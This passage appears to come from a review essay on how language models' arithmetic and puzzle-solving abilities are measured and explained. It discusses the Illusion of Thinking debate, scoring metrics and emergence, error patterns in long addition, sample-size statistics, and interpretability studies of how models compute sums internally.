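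Lawsen (2025) raised three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. First, a move takes about ten tokens, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which is over the limit. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the models scored zero for failing to find one. Third, several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, though there were too few trials for a precise figure.

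The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it covers, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs. They also dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. But the token limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early. That explanation does not fit the errors very well. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and running out of space does not cause a wrong move so early.

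Lawsen's third test replaces written working with something close to tool use. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can recall a short program and let a computer generate the 32,767 moves. A model may well be able to write this program without being able to list the moves itself.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and continued from the position reached, so no reply had to be long. The model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without progress.

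In River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The larger boat allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, just as a long sum without carries may be easier than a short one with a carry chain.

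Each additional disk doubles the number of moves, which makes any decline in accuracy look steep. If a model solved 90% of six-disk puzzles and its error rate per move stayed the same, it would solve 81% with seven disks, about 65% with eight, 18% with ten and 3% with eleven. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the decline, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after more than 100 moves with 10 disks. Hou and colleagues likewise found that models were less reliable at each step of longer calculations.

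Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse as a failure to execute a plan, since the models start out correctly. Giving the models the algorithm did not help, which supports this interpretation because it suggests that they did not lack a plan. Shojaee and colleagues take the same finding as evidence of a limit in reasoning. The two groups disagree largely about whether carrying out a known procedure is part of reasoning. Carrying out the procedure clearly matters for an arithmetic benchmark, which is meant to test whether a model can apply the column rule repeatedly. But a failure after 40 correct steps is poor evidence that the model does not know the rule.

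*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much performance depends on the set-up. Its system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It gave each move to a separate model call, discarded suspicious replies and took votes until one answer had a clear lead. A 50% chance of finishing without an error required an overall error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves. Language models can make the individual moves reliably enough if a program around them keeps track of progress and corrects errors.

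The original paper's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than its title. Reasoning models from early 2025 lost track during long sequences of moves well before they ran out of tokens, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. These experiments do not show where newer models fail.

### Setting a token budget

Output limits can cause the same problem in arithmetic tests. If a model writes out every digit product in long multiplication, using ten tokens for each, multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes about 4,000 tokens. Two 80-digit numbers take 64,000, the entire limit in the puzzle experiments, before the model starts adding the products. A tester can estimate this in advance and either raise the limit or leave out problems that don't fit. The limit should also leave room for models to check their work and correct mistakes.

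Replies that reach the output limit should form a separate category, and so should replies that stop early and say that the pattern continues. Rerunning a sample of these replies with twice the limit would show how many failures the limit caused. For other failures, the position of the first wrong step is useful, as it was in the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi.

A generous token budget also has a drawback, because it lets a model make up for unreliable steps by checking them repeatedly. Shojaee and colleagues allowed for this in one comparison by giving models with and without reasoning the same total number of tokens, so the models without reasoning could make more attempts. A simpler solution is to report token use along with accuracy.

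### Are the written steps the computation?

Correct working followed by a correct answer suggests that the model used the working to find the answer. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested the final step, from the working to the answer, in three models with one to three billion parameters. On 500 school word problems, the final answer matched the last number in the working 96% to 97% of the time. Wrong answers also matched it 91% to 96% of the time.

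Liu then took problems that the models had solved, edited the working and had the models write only the final answer. The table shows how often they gave the correct one:

| Working given to the model | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct steps, with a wrong number in place of the answer | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 40% | 18% | 6% |
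| Wrong numbers in the steps, but the correct answer | 100% | 99% | 58% |
| Original working | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Wrong numbers in the steps made almost no difference as long as the correct answer was there. The second and third rows show that Qwen could sometimes work out the answer from the earlier steps, but rarely did so when there was a wrong number to copy. (Gemma's lower scores arose partly because the test format did not suit it.)

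Larger models copied wrong numbers less often. When Liu inserted a wrong number after the correct answer, the small Qwen and Llama models copied it 87% to 95% of the time. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters copied it about 10% of the time, and a Llama model with eight billion did so between 5% and 32% of the time.

These experiments show how a model gets from finished working to a final answer, but not how it produced the last number in the working. Copying the last line is the right way to finish a long multiplication. Qwen3-8B did this with 62 × 79, repeating its wrong sum, 4858, as the final answer. A model that copies its answer may therefore still have calculated the earlier steps, but a correct answer does not prove that those steps were correct or that the model used them.

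For arithmetic, a more direct test would change a partial product and let the model continue. Suppose the working for 62 × 79 contains 568 instead of 558. A model that adds the numbers on the page should write 568 + 4340 = 4908. If it writes the correct answer, 4898, it has either corrected the error or calculated the product without relying on the written steps, as the network trained by Bai and colleagues learned to do.

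## How should answers be scored, and what do the errors show?

Suppose a model has to add 4,286,173 and 2,713,830. The sum is 7,000,003, because a carry starts in the tens, crosses four columns whose digits add up to 9 and reaches the millions. Here are three wrong answers, scored in four ways:

| Answer | Mistake | Exact match | Digits right | Edit distance | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
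| 6,000,003 | The carry is missing in the millions only | 0 | 6 of 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 6,999,903 | The carry out of the tens is missing | 0 | 2 of 7 | 5 | 0.001% |
| 700,003 | One zero is missing | 0 | 5 of 7 | 1 | 90% |

Edit distance is the fewest digits one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Relative error is the difference between the answer and the true sum, divided by the true sum.

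The second answer has almost no relative error but the fewest correct digits of the three, although a single missed carry could have produced it. Exact match marks all three answers wrong. It shows whether a user could rely on the number, while the other scores help identify what went wrong.

Scoring answers by numerical closeness can make a model look much more competent than it is. In *Close enough?*, Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of products right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. That average implies that at least 78% of the wrong answers were within 5% of the true product. A grader that accepted answers within 5% would therefore have scored the model at least 90%.

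### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some researchers have described emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire abruptly. Exact match can create this impression. If a model gets each of n digits right independently with probability p, its exact-match score is pⁿ, but the average number of wrong digits is n(1 − p), which changes much more evenly:

| Accuracy per digit | Wrong digits in a 20-digit answer | 5-digit answers right | 20-digit answers right |
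|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 95% | 82% |

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many reported jumps arise in this way. The arithmetic accuracy of the GPT-3 family seemed to jump as the models grew, especially on longer answers, but the improvement looked gradual when answers could earn partial credit. They also blamed small test sets, which can easily miss a weak ability. A model with a true accuracy of 1% has a 37% chance of getting none of 100 sums right. Schaeffer also produced an apparent jump in a vision model by applying similarly harsh scoring, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

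Exact match matters to users because they need the whole number. A bank balance with 19 of its 20 digits right is still wrong, so a rise from 1% to 82% in exact match is a real change in what the model is good for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that what a metric means for mastery of a task matters as well as its mathematical form. This is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that a sudden rise in exact match need not reflect a sudden change inside the model.

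Other critics dispute that claim itself. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the jumps disappear under other metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks began to rise only once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This also happened with continuous scores, such as the probability the model gave to the correct choice. But multiple-choice questions don't require a model to get a long string of digits right, so this result is weak evidence about arithmetic.

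The addition models that Zhao and colleagues trained from hundreds of random seeds are more relevant evidence. They split into a successful and a failing group even when scored with a continuous measure instead of exact match. But that measure was the largest prediction error on any one token of the answer, so an average over all tokens might show a smaller gap.

The formula pⁿ also treats every digit as equally likely to be wrong. The small network that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply made most of its mistakes in the middle digits. Measuring accuracy at each digit position shows this pattern, which a single average would hide.

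### When the grader supplies the earlier digits

Per-digit accuracy depends on whether the model predicts each digit from its own earlier digits, as in free generation, or from the correct ones. Some studies use the second method, known as teacher forcing, and score only the next digit at each step.

In the opening example, a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 6. In free generation, it may continue consistently with four 9s and reach 6,999,903, which has five wrong digits. With teacher forcing, it receives the correct 7, which shows that there was a carry, and it can then write zeros, so the same mistake produces only one wrong digit.

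*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out that in reversed answers, too, the model can work out the next carry by comparing each supplied digit with the digits in its column. The model therefore does not need to have tracked the earlier carries.

Teacher forcing and free generation give the same exact-match score if the model always picks the most probable digit. The model receives the same text under both methods until its first mistake, so any answer it gets fully right under one it also gets fully right under the other. Studies that use teacher forcing could therefore also report exact match.

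The difference between per-digit and whole-answer accuracy matters when comparing new network designs. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), all six networks reached 100% teacher-forced accuracy on sums of up to eight digits, but accuracy fell on longer ones. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) reports 87.2% for its best design on sums of 33 to 48 digits. If this is an average over digits and mistakes are independent, the design would get only about 0.4% of 40-digit sums entirely right. If the mistakes are concentrated in a few sums, it could get as many as 87% entirely right.

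### Where the models of 2025 went wrong

Error patterns can show which part of addition a model gets wrong. Bie and colleagues at Google studied these patterns in *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), using 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked for just the answer and also tried other prompts, but none clearly improved accuracy.

The grader looked for the correct sum anywhere in the reply, so if the sum was 1234, a reply containing 1234 would count as right even if its final answer was 9999. But the grader did not ignore spaces, so "1 234" would count as wrong. *The Confidence Shortcut* is stricter and scores every digit of a fixed-length answer, including leading zeros. In a version of its format for adding four-digit numbers, the answer to 47 + 38 would have to be 00085.

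Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, though some did better at certain lengths than at shorter ones. Bie and colleagues traced most of the errors to two causes.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted. For 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. In the study, an error counts as misalignment if the first six digits of the answer match such a shifted sum, for shifts of up to ten places. A random answer would match one about 0.002% of the time.

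A close-carry error is a carry wrongly added when a column totals 9, or missed when it totals 10, counting any carry into that column. The study identifies these errors by comparing the first wrong digit from the left with the total of the column to its right. The digit is one too high if the model wrongly added a carry and one too low if it missed one. For 11 + 19 = 30, any answer in the twenties is a close-carry error, because the units total 10 and the tens digit is one too low.

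| Model | Errors of these two types |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Chance cannot explain the close-carry errors, because a random first wrong digit would fit the definition of a close carry only about 2% of the time. Some models also wrote answers that were far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits, and the study counts these runaway answers separately.

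Edit distance separates the two main types of error fairly well. For numbers of 40 to 80 digits, most models' errors fell into two groups. Those with small edit distances often involved close carries, and those with large distances were often misalignments. A missed carry usually changes only a few digits, while a misalignment can change digits throughout the answer. Averaging the distances would obscure this difference.

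Misalignment seems to depend partly on tokenization. GPT-5, which uses three-digit tokens, was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also appear to use three-digit tokens. Their misalignment errors followed a similar pattern and most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models use single-digit tokens and usually shifted a number by one place. They made more misalignment errors overall, so single-digit tokens do not prevent misalignment.

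To test whether close-carry errors are independent, Bie and colleagues picked sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They kept only the sums that a model solved or got wrong through a close carry. If errors are independent and a model makes one at each close carry with probability p, the probability that it gets exactly i close carries right before its first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. They set p to match each model's overall error rate. For a model that solved half of these sums, p would be about 4.5%.

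The positions of the first slips often matched this prediction closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, though several models slipped less often than predicted at the last close carry. Hou, Zhou and colleagues found that errors become more frequent in longer sums. These results don't conflict with that finding, because sums with 15 close carries have similar lengths, so the test can't show whether p rises with length.

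Even Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution made a few errors. Sometimes it did not use the tool, and sometimes it copied the computed sum incorrectly.

### Tests of newer models

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested newer ones on October 31, 2026, on 20 problems at each of 11 sizes, covering sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The models had no calculator, but most could reason at a high setting or their highest, within a limit of 32,768 tokens.

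| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

The top three models made no mistakes on any product or on sums of up to 100 digits, the longest in *AI-rithmetic*. With extended reasoning, the best models of late 2026 therefore do not show the failures that Bie and colleagues found at those lengths. Some of the improvement may come from that reasoning, since Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer.

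The incorrect replies from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete, well within the token limit, and had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. One missing digit could cause hundreds of wrong digits by shifting all the others, so edit distance would be a useful additional measure.

Most of the other models' errors on long sums were unfinished replies, which Mohsenvand counted as wrong. Dalton instead excludes replies that reach the token limit, which was 2,048 in that study. This choice can change a score substantially. On 1,000-digit sums, Gemini 4 Argon got 9 right and 3 wrong, and ran out of tokens on 8. Its accuracy is 45% if unfinished replies count as wrong and 75% if they are excluded. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which finished only three replies, the figures are 10% and 67%.

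### Limited lookahead or noisy carries?

Close carries are hard for a model that writes from left to right, but there are different explanations of how it gets them wrong. Baeumel and colleagues argue that models look only one column ahead and guess when its digits add up to 9. They tested this on 100 three-digit sums of each of five kinds. The table shows how often the first digit of the answer was right:

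| Carry pattern | Example | One-column rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units crosses the tens | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

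The errors occur where the rule predicts, but less often than it predicts. A model that used no digits beyond the tens could not distinguish the last two kinds of sum, so it would average 50% across them however it guessed. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so both must have used some information from the units, though their lookahead beyond one column is weak.

Llama 3, which writes three digits at a time, showed the same weakness on six-digit sums. It often got the thousands digit wrong when a carry from the tens passed through the hundreds into the thousands.

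Adding more numbers makes larger carries possible, so looking only at the next column leaves the carry uncertain more often. With four numbers, Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the lookahead rule should get the first digit right 87.8% of the time. Given one solved example, Gemma scored 90.7% and Mistral 81.4%. However, Gemma got the units digit right only 72.8% of the time. Limited lookahead cannot explain those errors, because no carry enters the units column. Keeping track of four digits at once may be a separate difficulty.

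Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that models estimate carries on a continuous scale. They define the carry potential of a column as

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

where t₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, t₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. For 147 + 293, it is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40. If the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, it will easily slip below 1 in the first sum but not in the second.

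To test this, Qwen3-4B was given 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one digit errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and a curve based on normally distributed noise explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. In the best fit, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. With that much noise, a model would miss the carry into the hundreds about 34% of the time in 147 + 255 and practically never in 147 + 293.

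This account fits the definition that Bie and colleagues use. When two numbers are added, the column to the right totals 9 or 10 exactly when Φ is at least 0.9 and less than 1.1. Noise should therefore cause errors at all close carries, and most often when Φ is nearest to 1. The one-column rule predicts errors only where the two digits add up to 9, which happens in 10 of every 19 close carries. In the other nine, the digits add up to 8 with a carry coming in, or to 10 without one. Sorting the errors from *AI-rithmetic* by digit sum would be a simple way to compare the two explanations.

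### Odd and even digits in multiplication

The noise account does not apply neatly to multiplication. *Close enough?* tested it on 16,991 products, and for Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit numbers, the curve fitted worse than a flat line. Carries can be much larger in multiplication than in addition, and each column combines several digit products, so an error may have many causes.

Wrong tens digits often had the same parity as the correct ones (both odd or both even), though. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and the parity matched in 92.7% of these cases. Random wrong digits would match 44.4% of the time, since four of the nine other digits have the same parity. The share was 69.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but close to chance for a Llama and a Gemma model, which were much less accurate overall.

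*Close enough?* suggests that the Qwen models track parity (whether a number is odd or even) more reliably than the exact digit. A shortcut that the experiment does not test for could produce the same result. The parity of a product's tens digit depends only on the remainders of the two factors after division by 20. For 37 × 24, these are 17 and 4. Their product is 68, which leaves a remainder of 8, so the answer (888) must end in 08, 28, 48, 68 or 88. A model that had learned these remainders could determine that the tens digit is even without adding up the column.

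Of the wrong digits, 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which looks more like a carrying problem. But these figures are based on fewer errors, because only the largest products have digits in those columns.

### How many problems, runs and attempts?

Since a test uses only a sample of the possible problems, luck affects every score. If a model gets 95 of 100 sums right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%. *AI-rithmetic* used 100 sums at each length, so small dips in its accuracy curve may be due to chance. Estimating an accuracy near 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 sums. Mohsenvand's scores of 20 out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 84%.

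Giving two models the same problems makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on 100 sums, model A solves eight that B misses, and B solves three that A misses. A then leads by 5 percentage points. The formula Mohsenvand uses for such paired results gives a standard error of √(8 + 3)/100, or about 3.3 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead of one problem over Claude Opus 5.5 is even weaker evidence of a real difference. Gemini 4 Argon's 9 out of 20 on the longest sums is clearly worse than GPT-6.1 Sol's 19.

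Testing a sample of sums cannot prove that a model is right on all of them. Mohsenvand avoids sampling by limiting a small model's possible inputs. At each step of an addition, the Sketchpad system gives Qwen3.5-0.8B a picture of three cells, which hold two digits and a carry, and nothing from earlier steps. Ordinary software records the output and moves to the next column. Only 2,446 different pictures can occur across all of Sketchpad's operations, and after extra training the model handled every one correctly. The model's steps must therefore be right in calculations of any length, as long as the software presents the correct pictures. The guarantee does not cover lining up the columns, which the software does and which is difficult for many other models.

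Studies that train models also have to account for chance variation between training runs. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained recurrent networks to keep a running total modulo 5 over up to 40 numbers, then tested them on 80. Over seven seeds, one design averaged 70.8% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points, and another averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 22.4. If the scores followed a bell curve, the expected best of seven runs would be about 82% for the first design and over 99% for the second, so reporting only the best run would make the less reliable design look far better.

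A median, which Cho and colleagues report for addition, shows what a typical run achieves. With only a few runs, listing every score is even better. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* reports the mean and standard deviation of three runs, and some of its error bars extend beyond the possible range of 0% to 100%.

*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes a stricter test. An AI agent gave two small Qwen models new components for doing addition. The agent could practise on numbers of up to 12 digits, but the researchers fixed the pass mark in advance and kept the test problems hidden from it. All ten sessions scored 100% at every length up to 30 digits, with 100 sums per length, and the paper's graph shows the worst session instead of the best.

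A finished model can also give different answers to the same problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) gave eight models 32 attempts at each problem, in bases 7 and 10. There were 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length from 1 to 10 digits. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved on the first attempt, and Pass@32 the share solved at least once in 32 attempts:

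| Model and task in base 7 | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, three-digit addition | 8% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B, six-digit multiplication | 14% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, multiplication with seven or more digits | 0% | 0% |

If every problem in the second row had a 14% chance of success on each attempt, 32 attempts would solve about 99% of them. The model solved only 84%, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others. The first row shows no sign of this, since an 8% chance on every problem would give a Pass@32 of about 93%.

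A high Pass@32 shows that a model can produce the right answer, but this does not help someone who cannot tell which of the 32 answers is right. A faulty method can also score high. A model that used the one-column carry rule and guessed afresh each time would get about 36% of 20-digit sums right on one attempt, but would solve about 97% at least once in 32. Counting the problems a model gets right on all 32 attempts is a better test of whether it has a dependable procedure. This standard is demanding because a model that is right 98% of the time on each attempt would get all 32 right on only about half of the problems.

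## What do models compute internally when they answer correctly?

A model that solves every test problem on every attempt could be using any of several methods. To add 36 and 59, it could add the units, carry 1 and add the tens. It could also estimate that the sum is a little over 90, work out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and choose 95 as the nearest number ending in 5. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, both methods give the same answer to every problem, so researchers can't distinguish them with test questions and have to look inside the network.

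### Reading a value and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as a carry, from a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token. *Addition in Four Movements* trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B as the model prepared to answer three-digit addition problems. From about layer 19, the probes detected carries almost perfectly. The sum became readable at about the same depth, but it did not become the model's top candidate for the next token until layers 23 to 31.

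This order suggests that the model works out the sum before it prepares the output. However, a probe cannot show that the model uses the carry, or even calculates it. If the activations store the two units digits on a linear scale, a linear probe can add them itself and compare the total with 10.

Researchers test whether a model uses a quantity by changing the model's activations and checking how the output changes. In activation patching, they save one component's activations while the model solves one problem and insert them while it solves another. For example, they might insert a component's activations from 21 + 17 into the run on 226 − 68. If 38 becomes more likely as an answer and 158 less likely, the component matters for the calculation. Researchers can also switch a component off (ablation) or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering). An intervention that doesn't change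 the output is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have changed the wrong activations or missed a second copy of the information.

A model can contain information internally that doesn't determine its answer. In their tests of Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues also trained one probe to read the column sum and another to read the carry potential. When the model's digit didn't fit the two readings, they replaced it with the digit that did, which raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a related test, they supplied the true value of one quantity and read the other with a probe. Accuracy was 96.0% with the true carry and 90.5% with the true column sum. The carry was therefore the less reliable of the two, as the close-carry errors of other models also suggest.

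They also steered the model between answering 4 and answering 5 in cases where the two answers differed only by the carry. Activations close to the boundary needed a smaller push than those far from it, as their theory predicts. But they intervened in the final layer, just before the model outputs a digit, and derived the steering direction from cases where it had answered 4 or 5. The push may therefore have changed the output digit directly, without changing a carry that the model uses earlier.

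### Adding on a clock face

The clearest case of a learned algorithm comes from a much simpler task, modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value, like hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on all the others, which showed exactly how accurate it was but not how it found the answers.

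They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. An ordinary clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 9 + 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock, the correct answer. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

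With 113 numbers on a circle, the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's score of 1. The network solves this problem by using five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. The scores add up at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. If the five circles had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer one too high would score about −2.

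Interventions confirmed this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies that define the circles made the predictions much worse, while removing all other frequencies from the output improved them. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

A test score can be misleading during training. The network soon memorised its training problems, but its accuracy on new ones stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it would do with only the five frequencies and found improvement long before that, so the network was building the algorithm before its test score rose. Test accuracy jumped only when training removed what the network had memorised.

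### Different algorithms for the same task

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One had normal attention and used the method just described, which they call the Clock. The other gave every token equal attention and learned a method they call the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock, as 9 and 5 do, has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles,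 because numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another. One circle alone gave 32.8% accuracy, but six together gave 100%.

On a single circle, the two methods score a candidate answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between successive numbers. The extra factor in the second formula does not depend on c, so both methods rank the candidates in the same order unless that factor is zero. An exact-match test therefore cannot distinguish them, but their scores differ because a Pizza network is less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Recording a model's probabilities as well as its answers would tell researchers more about its mechanism, but only if they already knew what pattern to look for.

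Many networks used neither method. Zhong and colleagues found that, by a strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Finding an algorithm in one network is therefore weak evidence about what another network does, even if both are perfectly accurate.

### Partial rules in general-purpose models

Llama 3 8B can read and write any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't have to add such numbers digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find which parts of the model matter for short problems of this kind. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation together at the last position. Layers of neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

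Each of these neurons follows one crude rule, like the one that boosts answers from 150 to 180 for 226 − 68. Another neuron might boost even answers, and a third might boost answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three rules, and a further rule about size could narrow these to the correct answer, 158.

The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so removing one type did not make accuracy collapse. In Pythia-6.9B, another open model, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The same kind of rules already accounted for most of Pythia's accuracy at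 the earliest point in training when it was good at arithmetic.

The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, so a lack of rules covering them does not seem to explain the failures. However, their matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support. Nikankin and colleagues note that they defined the rule types themselves and that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. They also searched for the relevant parts of the model using only problems it had solved.

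Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a different account of similar models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and add using a version of the Clock method. Interventions showed that the helix is very important for addition and subtraction and also contributes to multiplication and division. An Alignment Forum post with the same title describes circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a straight component that represents size. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 shows whether a number is odd or even.

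These circles cannot distinguish 14 from 24, since both numbers have the same position on all three, so the model has to represent size in some other way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found separate paths for approximate size and the last digit in Anthropic's model Claude. When it added 36 and 59, one path produced a total of about 92 and another produced the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. Dalton describes this evidence as suggestive but not definitive.

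*A Geometric Calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, also describes a model that adds on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 5 adds 1 and 3 to get 4, and the circle of period 10 adds 6 and 8 to get 4. Goodfire presents the match between activations and sums as only correlational evidence. For causal evidence, it steered the model along all the circles at once, making them many times larger than normal. This shows that the circles can control the answer, but it is less clear how much they contribute at their normal size.

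The helix and the partial rules may be compatible explanations. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a rule in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, but its response could also depend on position on the circle of period 2. Likewise, the response of a neuron that activates for answers from 150 to 180 could depend on the helix's height. The accounts differ mainly in whether they describe individual neurons or the pattern the neurons form together.

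### Larger products and longer sums

Multiplication has fewer good shortcuts. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but their accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

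In 48 × 39 = 1872, the last digit depends only on 8 × 9 = 72. The first digit depends only on the 4 and the 3, because any product of a number in the 40s and a number in the 30s lies between 40 × 30 = 1200 and 49 × 39 = 1911. The middle digits, 8 and 7, depend on all four digits of the question. Deng and colleagues measured how well each digit of an answer can be predicted from only a few digits of the question, and found that the models' accuracy followed the same pattern. They conclude that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and add more complicated ones later, but never learn the multiplication algorithm.

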